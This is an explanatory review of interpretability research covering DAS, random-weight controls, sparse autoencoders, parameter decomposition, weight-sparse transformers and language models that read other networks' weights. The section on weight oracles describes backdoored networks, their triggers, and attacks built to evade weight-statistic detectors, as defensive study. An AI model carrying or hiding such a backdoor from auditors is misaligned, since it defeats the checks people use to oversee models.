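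The size of DAS's lead depends partly on averaging scores over layers, which favors methods that succeed in many of them. When only the best layer for each variable counts, the lead over neurons falls to 5.6 points, and neurons score higher on four of the 18 combinations. For the letter of the correct answer, swapping the whole vector succeeds every time in the best layer of every model, which DAS matches only for Gemma-2 on multiple choice. DAS does better when it has to separate one variable from another. For the position of the correct option, its best layers reach 84% to 96%, compared with 69% to 95% for the whole-vector swap.

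A lead across many layers could mean that the variable is present there in a rotated form, or that the rotation is flexible enough to produce the predicted outputs without such a variable. A random network would help distinguish these explanations, but the track can't use one in its current form because Mueller and colleagues discard every example that the model gets wrong, and a random network would get nearly all of them wrong.

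### A map that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the rotation gives way to a more flexible function. In their version of DAS, any reversible function φ may turn the activation into new coordinates, and its inverse turns them back after the swap. They prove that a perfect φ then exists for any network and any algorithm for the task, on five assumptions:

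- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds φ so that φ itself implements the algorithm. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many activations, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can give each activation a code in which every coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. Swapping coordinates between two runs then creates a mixed code that no ordinary input produces. The inverse of φ can map this mixed code to any unused activation, and the proof uses one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm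 predicts. In effect, φ contains a lookup table, so the network doesn't need a variable that matches the algorithm's.

The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task. Without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer, which has to be right for the alignment to be perfect. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, so they also ran experiments to see what training finds.

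### Random networks that pass the test

φ was a reversible neural network, which can be made more flexible by adding or widening layers. The smaller test network was an MLP with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on a numerical version of the matching-pairs task above. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the third layer, as it had in the original work on DAS. With the flexible map, it was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the two equalities are easier to find in the early layers, but this pattern disappears with the more flexible map.

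When Sutter and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, the most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The flexible map fitted poorly when the algorithm required the network to store the exact value of the first input, with accuracy staying around 50% even in the trained MLP. With 1,280,000 training examples, the map reached at most 55% accuracy on the training data itself, but with only 1,000 it fitted over 99% of them. A perfect map may exist, in line with the theorem, but be too complicated for a network of that size to learn.

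The larger experiment used the IOI task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. In a sentence such as "Ann and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", the pattern is ABBA and the answer is Ann. The score depends only on which of the two names the model ranks higher, so guessing again gives about 50%.

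With the flexible map, the models with random weights scored 100% at every size. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learned the task, and they scored lower after full training than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to read the input from them.

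The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost 100% at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. Maps therefore needed less flexibility to score highly as the model learned.

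These results came from a test set that shared names with the training set but no sentences. The flexible map scored 100% on both the trained model and the random 410-million-parameter model. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the flexible maps found no alignment in the random model. In the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100%, and the linear map scored fairly high. The 100% on the random model therefore seems to depend on the test names also being in the training set, unlike the 100% on the trained model.

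The result of a random control also depends on how long the researcher trains the map. On the random 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed level from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the method fails on random weights, as a sound method should.

### How much of this applies to ordinary DAS

The theorem does not cover the rotations used in ordinary DAS. Its proof needs an inverse map that can be chosen to send each mixed code to any activation. A rotation does not allow this, because once R is fixed, the swapped activation is a linear function of the two original ones.

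The measurements also favour linear maps, whose accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with the model's own performance on the task. The addition results in MIB are consistent with this. DAS was at chance for the carry in Gemma-2 and little better in Llama-3.1, so fitting a rotation evidently isn't enough to produce whatever variable one looks for.

Linear maps can still give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues found that they were sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. They also cite earlier work in which methods of this type scored above chance on models with random weights. Even a single direction in a 768-dimensional space has 767 adjustable numbers, and DAS usually fits several. MIB scores DAS on held-out examples, which rules out plain memorisation, but the experiment with names shows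 that new sentences may not be enough if they reuse the same words.

Some of DAS's 9.7-point lead over neurons may therefore come from fitting, but the published scores don't show how much. To estimate this, researchers could run DAS and the neuron mask on randomly initialised copies of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, keep all the examples, and score only which of the permitted answers the model assigns the highest probability. If DAS led by only one or two points there, most of its lead on real weights would probably reflect what the models have learned.

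Restricting DAS to rotations also has a drawback, because it assumes that networks store variables along directions, and a researcher may want to test that assumption. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the failure on addition may occur because the models have no carry variable or because they store it in a nonlinear form. A flexible map might find a carry stored that way, but it might also create one that the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution. They lean towards the linear hypothesis for IOI because linear scores follow the model's performance, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

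### Sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues applied the random-weight control to SAEs, using automated interpretability scores. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and describes the latent. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other text, and better predictions give a higher score. Heap and colleagues found that these scores do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

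Descriptions of latents from a random transformer may still be accurate, since the network can preserve the sparse structure of text. Sutter and colleagues prove that a random transformer almost surely gives different activations to different inputs (ignoring rounding). For example, an SAE could find a latent that fires on the word "Tuesday", even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Scores that reward more abstract latents, such as one that fires on many ways of expressing doubt, should be harder for a random network to match.

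An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which sounds like a claim about SAEs. The current title reflects a different reading of the result, that the problem is in the metrics. If so, SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, but automated interpretability scores can't show whether they do.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises part of the SAE instead of the language model, which keeps its real weights. Its baselines hold either the latents' directions or their firing patterns to random values and train the rest.

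| Score | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Full training adds 0.03 on the first two scores and nothing on the third. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* takes this as evidence that current SAEs do not reliably break a model's computation into its real parts. Its synthetic test supports that reading, because the SAEs missed most of the true features there too. The scores on real activations are weaker evidence by themselves. Sparse probing picks the best latents for each concept out of thousands, and some random latents among that many will probably correlate with the concept. The score could therefore be almost the same even if full training had produced much better latents.

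Randomizing the network's weights tests whether a score requires a model that has learned something, and randomizing values in the SAE tests whether it requires a fully trained SAE. Automated interpretability does badly on both tests, so a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found features the model learned. The MIB comparison avoids part of this problem because it changes the latents and checks whether an ordinary model's answer changes as predicted. SAE latents did worse than neurons in that comparison, but it covers only variables researchers had thought of in advance, and an SAE may represent others well.

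## Interpreting parameters in toy, sparse and ordinary language models

SAEs and DAS describe a network's activations, but researchers have also tried to interpret the weights that produce them, mainly in two ways. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an existing network into simple parts that should each do one job. Weight-sparse training produces a new network in which most weights are zero, so that the rest are easier to interpret. Parameter decomposition has recovered the known mechanisms of toy models almost perfectly, but researchers can't score it the same way on a language model.

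### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, most of which are not needed for any one input. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered, and users had to choose in advance how many to keep. Each component was as large as the whole network, which made the method computationally demanding.

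Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction, V, and writes to another, U. If it receives the activation a, it outputs U multiplied by the number V·a. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of such matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

The sum can contain more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that are in superposition.

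Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) learns which subcomponents an input needs by ablating them at random. Each training step works as follows:

1. A small network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, on the current input.
2. The procedure draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)r.
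3. It runs the network with the altered weights and compares the output with the original output.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the subcomponents and the small networks to reduce the difference. Two penalties keep the sum of the subcomponents close to W and the importances close to 0.

If g is 1, m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1, so the output has to stay about the same however much the subcomponent is ablated.

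The unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to the output and B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only A changes the output by 3, so the method has to count both as needed. Without this rule, a decomposition could have a separate component for each training input, with only that component active on that input. It would reproduce every output like a lookup table, without showing how the network works.

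### Toy models with known mechanisms

The simplest toy model compresses five features into two dimensions and reconstructs them with x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.7, then Wx is 0.7 times the first column of W, because the other columns are multiplied by zero. Each column is needed only when its feature is active, so the true mechanisms should be five matrices that each contain one column of W and zeros elsewhere.

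Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for this model. SPD used five, one per column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The researchers compared each column with its closest subcomponent, measuring their cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths. The average similarity was 1.000 for both this model and one with 40 features in ten dimensions, and the average length ratios were 0.993 and 1.010. APD's length ratios were about 0.9, so its components were too small. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix into the middle of each model, SPD's similarity score was still 1.000, but APD failed.

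The correct decomposition was less certain in a model that computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, as expected. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, but SPD found subcomponents that acted together as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues, who were originally unsure what to expect for this matrix, concluded that SPD was right and that APD had used a poor setting. Their evidence is reasonable, since SPD reproduced the network's computations more closely, but the accepted answer came from the method being tested. SPD also produced roughly one subcomponent per feature when the penalty on importance was too high. The correct decomposition is therefore less certain for a toy model trained by gradient descent than for a compiled transformer.

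### Small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers by letting the importance of a subcomponent depend on the surrounding tokens. The toy transformer had two attention layers with one head each. In every sequence a special token appeared twice, and the model had to predict the token that had followed it the first time. This takes two steps. At the position after the first special token, the model records which token came before. At the second special token, it looks up that position and copies the token there.

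The decomposition recovered this circuit. It used one subcomponent in each of five weight matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. Its outputs were almost identical to the original model's, but the attention patterns in the first layer differed noticeably, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish even for a toy transformer.

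They also decomposed GPT-2 Small, but on only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, a few of them specific to one athlete's name. Suppressing the directions for one athlete's name in the original model made that athlete's sport less likely and had little effect on the other sentence.

Two prompts constrain only a small part of a network. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) applied standard parameter decomposition to a 12-layer transformer using only two prompts. The subcomponents reproduced the model's outputs on those prompts, but ablating any of them badly disrupted the model on unrelated text.

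### Decomposing a whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model, leaving out only the embedding matrices. Random ablation had been enough for many toy models, but it caused several problems on language models. For example, an optimiser could find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal did far more damage than random ablation.

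Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each affect the output slightly, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Under random ablation, these effects mostly cancel out, and the output typically shifts by about 0.3. An adversary who removes only the positive ones shifts it by 5.

The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a second kind of ablation, which uses gradient ascent to find the values of r that do the most damage. It also penalises subcomponents that are needed very often, which favours splitting unrelated jobs into separate subcomponents. The decomposition uses 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 are active at each token.

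The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. Cross-entropy loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. "Pretraining compute recovered" is the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss as the decomposed model.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
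| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with unneeded ones ablated at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random ablation raises the loss by only 0.13, but this undoes almost three quarters of the training because loss falls slowly late in training. The fourth row matters most for interpretation because it uses only the subcomponents that are supposed to explain the output. Those subcomponents perform about as well as a model that has completed about 12% of its training.

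For adversarial ablation, Bushnaq and colleagues report the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. It depends on how many steps the adversary gets.

| Adversary's steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore much worse than random guessing, even though the adversary may ablate only what the decomposition treats as unneeded.

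Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. In the example with 100 subcomponents, the small effects could be harmless noise that an adversary adds up, and a decomposition that ignores them might still be the most useful one. Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same ablations across a batch of texts so that it can't exploit the noise in a single text. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

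SPD's perfect scores on the toy models didn't reveal these problems. Once a method scores 1.000, the benchmark can't show whether stricter training would help.

### Comparisons with other methods

Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other method with a published figure for pretraining compute recovered. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents recovered 10%, compared with 8% to 27% for VPD across a whole model. But GPT-4 is vastly larger than the model used for VPD, and Bushnaq's team points out that the measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

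The researchers compared VPD more directly with transcoders, which imitate an MLP using sparse latents. When they replaced all four MLP layers, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. But the comparison measured the model's final output, which VPD is trained on, while standard transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's output. VPD no longer had a clear lead when the researchers trained and evaluated the methods on a range of matching objectives. It still did better when the evaluation differed from the training objective.

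VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of standard transcoders, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. To measure this, they showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent or latent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

The tendency to leave spare capacity unused did carry over from the toy models. SPD left 15 of its 20 subcomponents unused in the smallest toy model. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, by the measure in this test, whether it had half or four times the usual number available. By contrast, the number of latents that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to their size.

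Bushnaq's team also edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o", and compared this edit with LoRA fine-tuning. With 947 examples, LoRA achieved a similar result with fewer side effects. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers had picked a task that seemed well suited to VPD, so the comparison may favor the manual edit.

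### Checks without an answer key

On a toy model, researchers can check whether the subcomponents match the true columns, whether the number of subcomponents is correct, and whether each is active only for its own feature, but they cannot do any of these checks on a language model.

One substitute is to run the decomposition twice from different random starting points and compare the results. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that two decompositions of the four-layer language model had an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.48 for U and 0.51 for V. On the toy models, the similarity to the true columns was 1.000. If both runs had found a unique set of true subcomponents, they would agree almost perfectly, so many subcomponents seem to depend on the starting point.

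Some of this disagreement may be harmless. The identity matrix in the two-dimensional toy model can be written as a sum of two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, all of them correct. A language model may contain many mechanisms of this kind. Researchers could test this by grouping subcomponents that are active together and comparing the groups across runs.

Vigouroux and Sharkey got better agreement by decomposing only the mechanisms for a chosen set of inputs. A catch-all component holds everything else, and training on ordinary text stops the chosen subcomponents from interfering with it. On a toy model, they targeted three of 100 mechanisms and recovered exactly those three. On the four-layer model, they used the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs agreed strongly, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents also appeared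 in a decomposition of just one of the prompts.

In their most demanding test, they chose two pairs of subcomponents in the 12-layer transformer and swapped the directions that each pair wrote to. As they had predicted, the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. The decomposition had not been optimised for this, so the test could have failed. However, these completions are short memorised sequences, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect editing broader knowledge to be harder.

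### Training models with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers on Python code. After each update, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix, setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

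Circuits were found by learning a mask that removed as many neurons and channels as possible while the model could still do a given task. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The mask can only remove whole neurons or channels, so a computation that would be simple along other directions looks large, and the ratio doesn't show that the dense model's computations are 16 times more complex.

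One circuit uses 12 nodes and nine edges to close a string with the matching quotation mark. The first MLP layer produces one signal that marks any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the text.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. The practical value of sparse models depends largely on whether they reveal anything about dense ones.

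### Scoring single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write 100 short Python functions that might identify such tokens. One function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

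They then scored each function f by restoring the weight at some positions and leaving it at zero elsewhere. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. Restoring the weight only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.001, which undoes 90% of the increase. Restoring it only where f is false lowers the loss to 2.008, which undoes 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8.

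A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75. The function can be true at no more than half of the positions, because one that is always true would score perfectly without being informative. For the strictest test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the chosen function again on ten new text samples. The average score had to pass reliably and be clearly higher than an uninterpretable weight's score.

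| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from each model. Choosing the best of 100 functions is a form of fitting, which can inflate the results. In Pythia, the functions seemed to explain 12% of the weights on the text used to write them, but almost none in the strictest test.

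Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the gap between sparse and dense models widens when they discard unreliable descriptions. For the two story models, which have the same architecture, the gap widens only when measured as a ratio, which rises from 1.6 to 6.4. The difference stays at about 8 percentage points in all three columns. They also claim in the abstract that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights are interpretable, but the figure is 10 to 15% in the strictest test.

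A dense model can also contain many interpretable weights even if they are a tiny share of the total. About 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero, so the dense story model has roughly 50 times as many nonzero weights. If the sampled weights are typical, the dense model has about eight times as many interpretable weights as the sparse one.

The absolute rates also depend on the test. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when functions could examine only the current token and 0.83 when they could also examine earlier ones. Some weights that fail may therefore have a simple role that these functions can't express. Even a weight that passes has only a description of when it matters, not of what it computes.

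### Do sparse models tell us about dense ones?

Gao and colleagues' best evidence that they do comes from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with "]" or "]]". The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the whole context, and outputs "]]" if the average is high enough. For example, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should close a long nested list as if it were flat.

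The full sparse model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the mistake isn't specific to sparse training. The researchers had predicted the mistake from a sparse circuit, so finding it in dense models is stronger evidence than a match with something already known. But the prediction is about behaviour, and a dense model could fail on long lists for a different reason.

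The circuit also predicts, more specifically, that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier code comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with "]]". The sparse model did make this mistake. Dense models that made the same mistake would be more likely to share the mechanism, because the length of the list couldn't explain the error.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quote after a double-quoted string. A similar edit, meant to make it predict a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridges can find directions in the dense model that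 influence the chosen behaviour, but not that the dense model has the same circuit. Training also fits the sparse model to the dense one, so a sparse model trained alone might match it less well.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their scoring to dense models once researchers find a better unit than the single weight. VPD's subcomponents are an obvious candidate. Researchers could score them on the four-layer language model and compare the results with scores for the model's raw weights and for random rank-one matrices that also sum to those weights. If VPD's subcomponents passed much more often than the random matrices, the advantage would have to come from how VPD splits the weights, since both sets have the same form and the same sum.

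## Language models that read the weights of other networks

Someone still has to interpret the parts that parameter decomposition produces. A more direct approach is to give the weights to a language model and ask it what the network does. Some researchers train a language model to do this, and others use general-purpose models without further training.

The main reason to have a language model read another network's weights is to find backdoors. A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then does something an attacker chose. Methods that study activations need an input that sets off the behaviour, but the weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone activates it. An auditor usually doesn't know the trigger, and testing may never find it. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites work by Draguns and colleagues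 on backdoors that no efficient procedure can set off without the trigger.

### Detectors built on weight statistics

Simple statistics of a network's weights contain a lot of information about the network. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues used them to predict the accuracy of small trained networks almost perfectly, without running the networks. In 2024, Huster and colleagues trained linear classifiers on such statistics to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. Kabra and colleagues report that these classifiers did about as well as methods that run the network.

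A classifier of this kind learns from backdoored examples, so it may recognise only the attacks it was trained on. Pitzalis and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that good results on known attacks did not carry over to unseen ones in adapters, the small sets of weights added to a model to fine-tune it. An auditor can't know which attack to expect, so Kabra's team tried training a detector without any examples of attacks.

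### Teaching a language model to run a tiny network

They began with the simpler question of whether a language model can use weights as input. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on very small transformers. Each target network has one layer and about 2,000 weights, and sorts short token sequences into ten classes. The link between tokens and classes is random, so the targets do nothing meaningful.

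Kabra's team split every weight matrix into rows. A learned linear layer converted each row into a vector of the size that Qwen uses for a word, and a second vector identified its source matrix. Qwen then processed these vectors like words in a sentence. Every training step used a new target network, so Qwen couldn't succeed by memorising particular networks.

The basic operation in a network is the dot product, which multiplies each entry of a weight row by the matching entry of an activation vector and adds up the results. Qwen learned this operation by training on random matrices. Its accuracy at picking the largest of ten dot products stayed near chance (10%) for about 2,000 steps, then jumped to about 92%.

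The next task was to compute a whole MLP block in one pass, and here accuracy stopped at 45%. The block computes

h_out = h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h),

where h is the incoming activation and GELU is a nonlinear function. Because the block adds its result to h, h alone often gives away the answer. Suppose that h is (3, 1) and the task is to say which entry of the output is larger. If the MLP adds (0.4, 0.9), the output is (3.4, 1.9), and the first entry is still larger. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier that used h and ignored the MLP's weights was right 45.1% of the time. Qwen had evidently learned the same shortcut. Compared with a chance level of 10%, its score would have looked like good evidence that it could read weights.

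The solution was to split each run of the target between Qwen and ordinary code. Qwen makes five passes and computes one matrix-vector product in each. Ordinary code does everything in between, such as applying the nonlinear functions and adding the result back to h. Qwen trained on random matrices first and on trained targets last. The skill carried over well, since accuracy on trained targets was already 88–93% at the start of the last stage. Accuracy reached 99% on targets that Qwen had not seen.

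Code could also do the five multiplications exactly, with very little computation. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge this and say they only wanted to know whether a language model can work with weights at all. Reproducing a network's outputs also does not explain what the network does.

### From harmless anomalies to backdoors

For the second experiment, Kabra and colleagues generated about 4,400 small networks. Some were normal and others had anomalies such as dead neurons, added noise or enlarged attention weights, but none had a backdoor. They trained Qwen to answer 17 questions about the networks' weights, such as whether one pathway dominates the attention layer. They then gave the resulting model, which they call a weight oracle, 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, and combined its answers to 13 of the questions into one suspicion score.

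Kabra and colleagues describe one of the anomalies as the closest thing to a backdoor in the training data. In networks with this anomaly, a particular token pushes the output towards a particular class wherever it appears. The backdoors in the test also link one token to one class. Retraining the oracle without this anomaly would show how much the result depends on it.

On the standard attack, the oracle had an average AUROC of 0.93 over five runs. At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 networks had a backdoor, an auditor would catch about nine of them and have to investigate almost 200 clean networks.

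The researchers then tested four types of attack together and compared the oracle with two hand-designed statistics: the total size of the weights, and a combination of several measures of the attention weights that the standard attack relies on. The table shows AUROC for each type of attack. Its last column is for an oracle that started from the model trained to simulate networks.

| Attack | Total size | Attention statistic | Oracle | Oracle started from simulator |
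|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Trained to look normal to the statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mostly bypasses attention | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Much fainter | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The oracle's overall AUROC is 0.81. The attention statistic works very well on the standard attack and no better than chance on the last two, while the oracle does reasonably well on all four. If this test also used 50 backdoored networks, there were only about a dozen of each type, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

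It is unclear whether the oracle has any advantage on the standard attack. It scores slightly below the attention statistic in the table, but Kabra and colleagues report 0.93 for the oracle and only 0.75 for their best attention statistic in the earlier test of that attack alone.

The comparison also lacks an important baseline, a smaller detector trained on the same anomalies. The two statistics are fixed formulas, so the oracle's advantage over them could come from using a language model or simply from training on varied anomalies. A linear classifier applied to Qwen's early layers separated clean from backdoored networks with an AUROC of 0.88, which suggests that much of the signal is easy to extract. Kabra and colleagues say it is an open question whether a smaller detector would do as well as the oracle.

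Starting from the simulator lowered the overall AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73. Performance improved on the standard attack but fell to about chance on the faintest one. In every row, the last column is within about 0.05 of the attention statistic, so this oracle may rely on much the same signal. So a skill that Qwen had learned to 99% accuracy made it worse at a second task on the same kind of synthetic network. However, Kabra's team copied only the layers that feed weights into Qwen. Most of what Qwen had learned about multiplication was presumably in other layers, so this was a limited test of whether the skill carries over.

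### General-purpose models and shuffled weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could work with network weights without special training. They called this weight-space programming. Astra read the raw weights of a small network and named the game the network had learned to play. It also wrote its own networks and repaired a small language model. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues started repeating these experiments a day later for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

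Researchers gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks that each play a simple video game on a 10 × 10 grid. Both models named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the values within each matrix, both models did no better than chance. Shuffling preserves the architecture and changes only the order of the values, so the correct answers must have depended on that order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not pass this check. It identified 11 of 28 networks correctly with the original weights and 4 of 14 with shuffled weights, which is about the same rate.

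The arrangement of the weights mattered mostly in the first layer. The prompt includes a description of what each input channel represents, such as the player or the obstacles, and each first-layer weight belongs to one cell of the grid. If no obstacle ever appears in a cell, training never changes the obstacle weights for that cell, and they stay small. The first layer is therefore roughly a map of where things appear in the game, and a person can see the same map by plotting the sizes of the weights.

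To test whether Astra could read more than this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three additional games. Astra recovered the layout every time but missed most of the rules. In one game, a falling asteroid has to dodge bullets from a spaceship below it. Astra called this game Frogger all three times. It correctly described a player moving down past moving hazards, but never identified the ship as their source.

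Networks that Astra wrote itself were much easier to read. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated Astra's Breakout network into Python code, working only from the weights and a description of the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But only 815 of this network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, whereas a normally trained network has almost no zero weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports similar sparsity in 21 transformers that language models wrote for language tasks, with 99% of the parameters exactly zero. These networks resemble Tracr's compiled transformers, so being able to read them is weak evidence that trained models can be read.

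### Permuting the labels

A language model can read real structure in a network's weights and still be guessing what that structure means. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested for this with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Opus 5.5 received all the weights as text, without tools or class names.

One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes. Opus named the dataset with 90% confidence. Its evidence was sound because classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 in CIFAR-10 are vehicles and the rest are animals, and the classifier's output weights show the same split.

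Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change how the network processes an image. Opus found the split at the new positions. But it named the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order, so all nine class pairs it described were wrong. For example, it identified automobile and truck as deer and horse. Opus therefore got the grouping from the weights and the names from its prior knowledge of CIFAR-10. Shuffling can't separate these two sources, because it destroys the grouping as well.

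Opus relied on familiar datasets in other cases too. It named CIFAR-10 for all three classifiers of fast-food photographs. Another classifier identified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus said with 70% confidence that it classified animal photographs, and interpreted its output for trees as "frog".

Familiarity doesn't explain everything, however. With the same prompt wording and the same number of inputs and outputs, Opus identified that a classifier of Japanese characters had learned from grayscale strokes rather than colour photographs. It also identified that training had stopped after about three steps for some networks. Each of these networks stores a variance that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at every step, so a value near 0.9³ = 0.73 suggests three steps.

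Ahmed ran most conditions only once, including the one with renumbered outputs, and did not test Astra. Following 125,000 weights may also be too much for any reader without a calculator.

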